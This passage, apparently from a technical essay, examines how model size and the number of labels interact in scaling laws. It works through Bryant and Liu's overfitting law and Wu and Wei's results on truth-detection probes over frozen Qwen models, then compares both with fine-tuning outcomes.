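$L$ is the lowest validation loss during training, $E$ is the floor, and $L_0$ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. For $K$ classes, $L_0$ is $\ln K$, which is 0.69 for two classes. $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of different examples, and $T$ is the number of examples seen, counting repeats. Training on 30 labels for 20 epochs gives $D = 30$ and $T = 600$. The remaining letters are constants that the researchers fit to measurements.

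The three terms of $h$ stand for too few parameters, too little training and overfitting. If any of them becomes very large, $h/(1+h)$ approaches 1 and the loss approaches $L_0$. This happens when $D$ approaches zero, so the predicted loss levels off at chance, whereas under a power law it would keep rising. When $h$ is small, $h/(1+h)$ is close to $h$, and the formula behaves like a sum of power laws.

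The overfitting term grows with model size, while the term $a/N^{\alpha}$ shrinks. With long training the middle term disappears, and the loss is lowest where the other two balance:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\alpha\,a\,D^{\delta}}{\gamma\,c}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\gamma)}$$

The best model size therefore grows with the dataset. Bryant and Liu trained networks with 13,000 to 74 million parameters on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With all 60,000 training images, the best size was around 250,000 parameters.

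Their fitted constants also show how the effect of model size changes with the number of labels. The table gives the predicted loss after long training for the smallest and largest networks they trained on CIFAR-100, where chance-level loss is 4.61.

| Labelled images | 84,000 parameters | 7.5 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.27 | 4.38 |
| 2,000 | 3.36 | 3.64 |
| 8,000 | 2.17 | 2.07 |
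| 50,000 | 1.58 | 0.85 |

With 500 labels both networks are close to chance and the larger one is slightly worse. With 50,000 the larger one is far better.

The penalty for extra size is mild. On both MNIST and CIFAR-100, the exponent $\gamma$ is about 0.11, so ten times the parameters raise the overfitting term by less than 30%. The size of the penalty on CIFAR-100 is uncertain, because the 95% interval for $\gamma$ runs from 0.03 to 0.15. In the other two experiments, $\gamma$ is 0.00 for a physics simulation and 0.03 for a small language model.

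Bryant and Liu tested the law by predicting runs with more computation or more data than those they had fitted it to. Across their own four experiments and five published sets of language-model runs, their law had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests. Support for the ceiling is mixed, since removing it nearly doubled the fitting error on CIFAR-100, from 0.062 to 0.114, but made no real difference on MNIST.

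All of this describes training from scratch, where the network has to learn its features from the labelled images, whereas fine-tuning starts with features the network has already learned. In Kolesnikov and colleagues' released results, both pre-trained ResNets were far above chance on CIFAR-100 with 500 labels, and the larger one was ahead. The law is therefore poor evidence that a large pre-trained model will overfit thirty labels. Its ceiling also doesn't fit a prompted model, which can start well above chance with no labels.

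### Probes with 32 to a million labels

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) gives the most direct evidence on how labels and size combine in pre-trained models. A probe is a small classifier that reads a frozen model's activations, the vectors inside the network. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models from five families, using ten training set sizes from 32 to a million labels in total, with three random samples at each size.

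One of their tasks is to tell true statements from false ones. The statements come in pairs that differ only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". The wording around the answer therefore doesn't reveal which statement is true. The test set has 36,000 statements, compared with 210 reviews in CLUES, so sampling noise is tiny.

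They measure error as 1 − AUROC. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen false statement a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. A probe that scores statements at random has an AUROC of 0.5 and an error of 0.5.

The main probe reads every layer at every token. With a million labels, its error on the seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of decoders, closely follows a power law:

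$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

$E$ now stands for error, and $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the model's size lowers this error floor by about 14%. With fewer labels, the probe has covered only part of the distance from chance to the floor:

$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

$D$ is the number of labels and $B$ is a constant, 3,400 for this family. The fraction is the part of the distance still to cover. It is 1 with no labels, one half when $D = B/\sqrt{N}$, and close to 0 when labels are plentiful.

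For the 72-billion-parameter model with 1,000 labels, the floor is $0.15 \times 72^{-0.22} \approx 0.059$. The square root of 72 is about 8.5, so $D\sqrt{N}$ is about 8,500 and the fraction is $3{,}400/11{,}900 \approx 0.29$. The predicted error is

$$0.059 + 0.441 \times 0.29 \approx 0.18$$

The next table repeats the calculation for other label counts and for the smallest model.

| Labels | 0.5B | 72B | Gain from size | Share of error removed |
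|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 73% |
| 100,000 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 68% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 67% |

The gain from size is smallest with 32 labels, peaks at about 0.27 near 1,800 labels, and then shrinks to 0.12. Measured as the share of error removed, the gain also starts small but barely declines after its peak.

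The gap between the two models peaks above its final value of 0.12 because the larger model needs fewer labels to approach its floor. Over some range of label counts, it is close to its floor while the smaller model is still near chance. If both had covered half the distance to their floors at the same number of labels, the gap would have grown towards 0.12 without a peak, even though the floors differ.

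### How far to trust the prediction at 32 labels

The predicted gain of 0.03 at 32 labels is the same size as the law's typical error over the 70 Qwen2.5 measurements, so the law can't show whether the 72-billion-parameter model has any real lead there. But the predicted gap of 0.26 at 1,000 labels is far too large for fitting error to explain, since the largest error is 0.115.

Part of the error comes from using one constant for all seven sizes. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the smallest needed 8,200 labels to cover half the distance to its floor and the largest 240, whereas the formula with a single $B$ gives about 4,800 and 400. With the separate values, the gain at 32 labels is about 0.05 and the typical error is 0.017, so a small real lead is plausible.

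Improvement with model size is also less regular than the formula predicts. The next table compares the formula's prediction of how many labels are needed to reach an error of 0.20 with the number read from the measured curves.

| Model | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 57,000 | 310,000 |
| 1.5B | 13,000 | 11,000 |
| 3B | 7,200 | 3,100 |
| 7B | 3,800 | 6,200 |
| 14B | 2,300 | 2,100 |
| 32B | 1,400 | 4,700 |
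| 72B | 850 | 480 |

The 32-billion-parameter model needed more labels than the 3-billion-parameter model. Researchers who compared only those two sizes at a few thousand labels could reasonably have concluded that size doesn't help.

The halfway point also depends on the model family. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the fitted constants put it at about 140 labels in Qwen3.5 and 1,200 in Qwen2.5, so the gain from size appears with far fewer labels in Qwen3.5. At 32 labels, the formula predicts that the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model leads the 0.8-billion one by 0.06, more than three times the typical fitting error for that family.

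The choice of probe makes an even bigger difference. Wu and Wei also trained a simpler probe that reads only the last token at one layer. On the 7-billion-parameter model it has 3,584 weights, while the main probe has 100,352. Its error falls more gradually with extra labels, so the fraction in its law has an additional exponent, $g$:

$$\frac{B^{g}}{B^{g} + (D\sqrt{N})^{g}}$$

For Qwen2.5, $B$ is 304 and $g$ is 0.61. With these constants and a floor estimated from the paper's other results, the 72-billion-parameter model leads the smallest by roughly 0.17 at 32 labels, and the lead peaks at about 0.23 with several hundred. So the differences between the frozen models are already detectable with 32 labels, but the main probe has too much to learn from so few labels. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the simpler probe was better below about 9,100 labels.

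### The same hump in fine-tuning

Several fine-tuning results follow part of this curve. Under classic fine-tuning on MNLI, RoBERTa-large's lead over RoBERTa-base appeared only after 30 labels and was slightly smaller at 1,000 than at 500. The average gain from a larger model across most of the T5 tasks rose slightly from 32 to 512 examples and then dipped. For Gemma-2, the gain shrank between 30 and 150, which would fit a peak at or below 30.

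These matches are a weak test of the law. It predicts that the gap between larger and smaller models rises and then falls as labels are added, so a growing, level or shrinking gap across two or three label counts can fit it. The probe law also assumes that accuracy starts at chance, which need not hold for methods that keep the word-prediction layer. If the larger model is already ahead with no labels, the gain from size may be largest there.

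Full fine-tuning also differs from probing in ways that could move the peak or remove it. Classic fine-tuning can damage the model's features, and its gradients can vanish on their way through 24 layers, as they did in the failed BERT-large runs. Both problems could delay the gain from size, and probing avoids them because the model is frozen. But fine-tuning can create features that the frozen model lacks, so it may reach a lower floor, and it may help the smaller model more. The measure differs too, since a probe that ranks statements well can still have poor accuracy if thirty labels place the boundary between "true" and "false" badly.

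Like the closed-book questions in the T5 experiments, the truth task also favours large models, because a model can't learn where Bruce Darnell served from labels on other people's careers. The gap between the floors may therefore be wider for truth than it would be for film reviews, where even small models have learned most of the words that matter.
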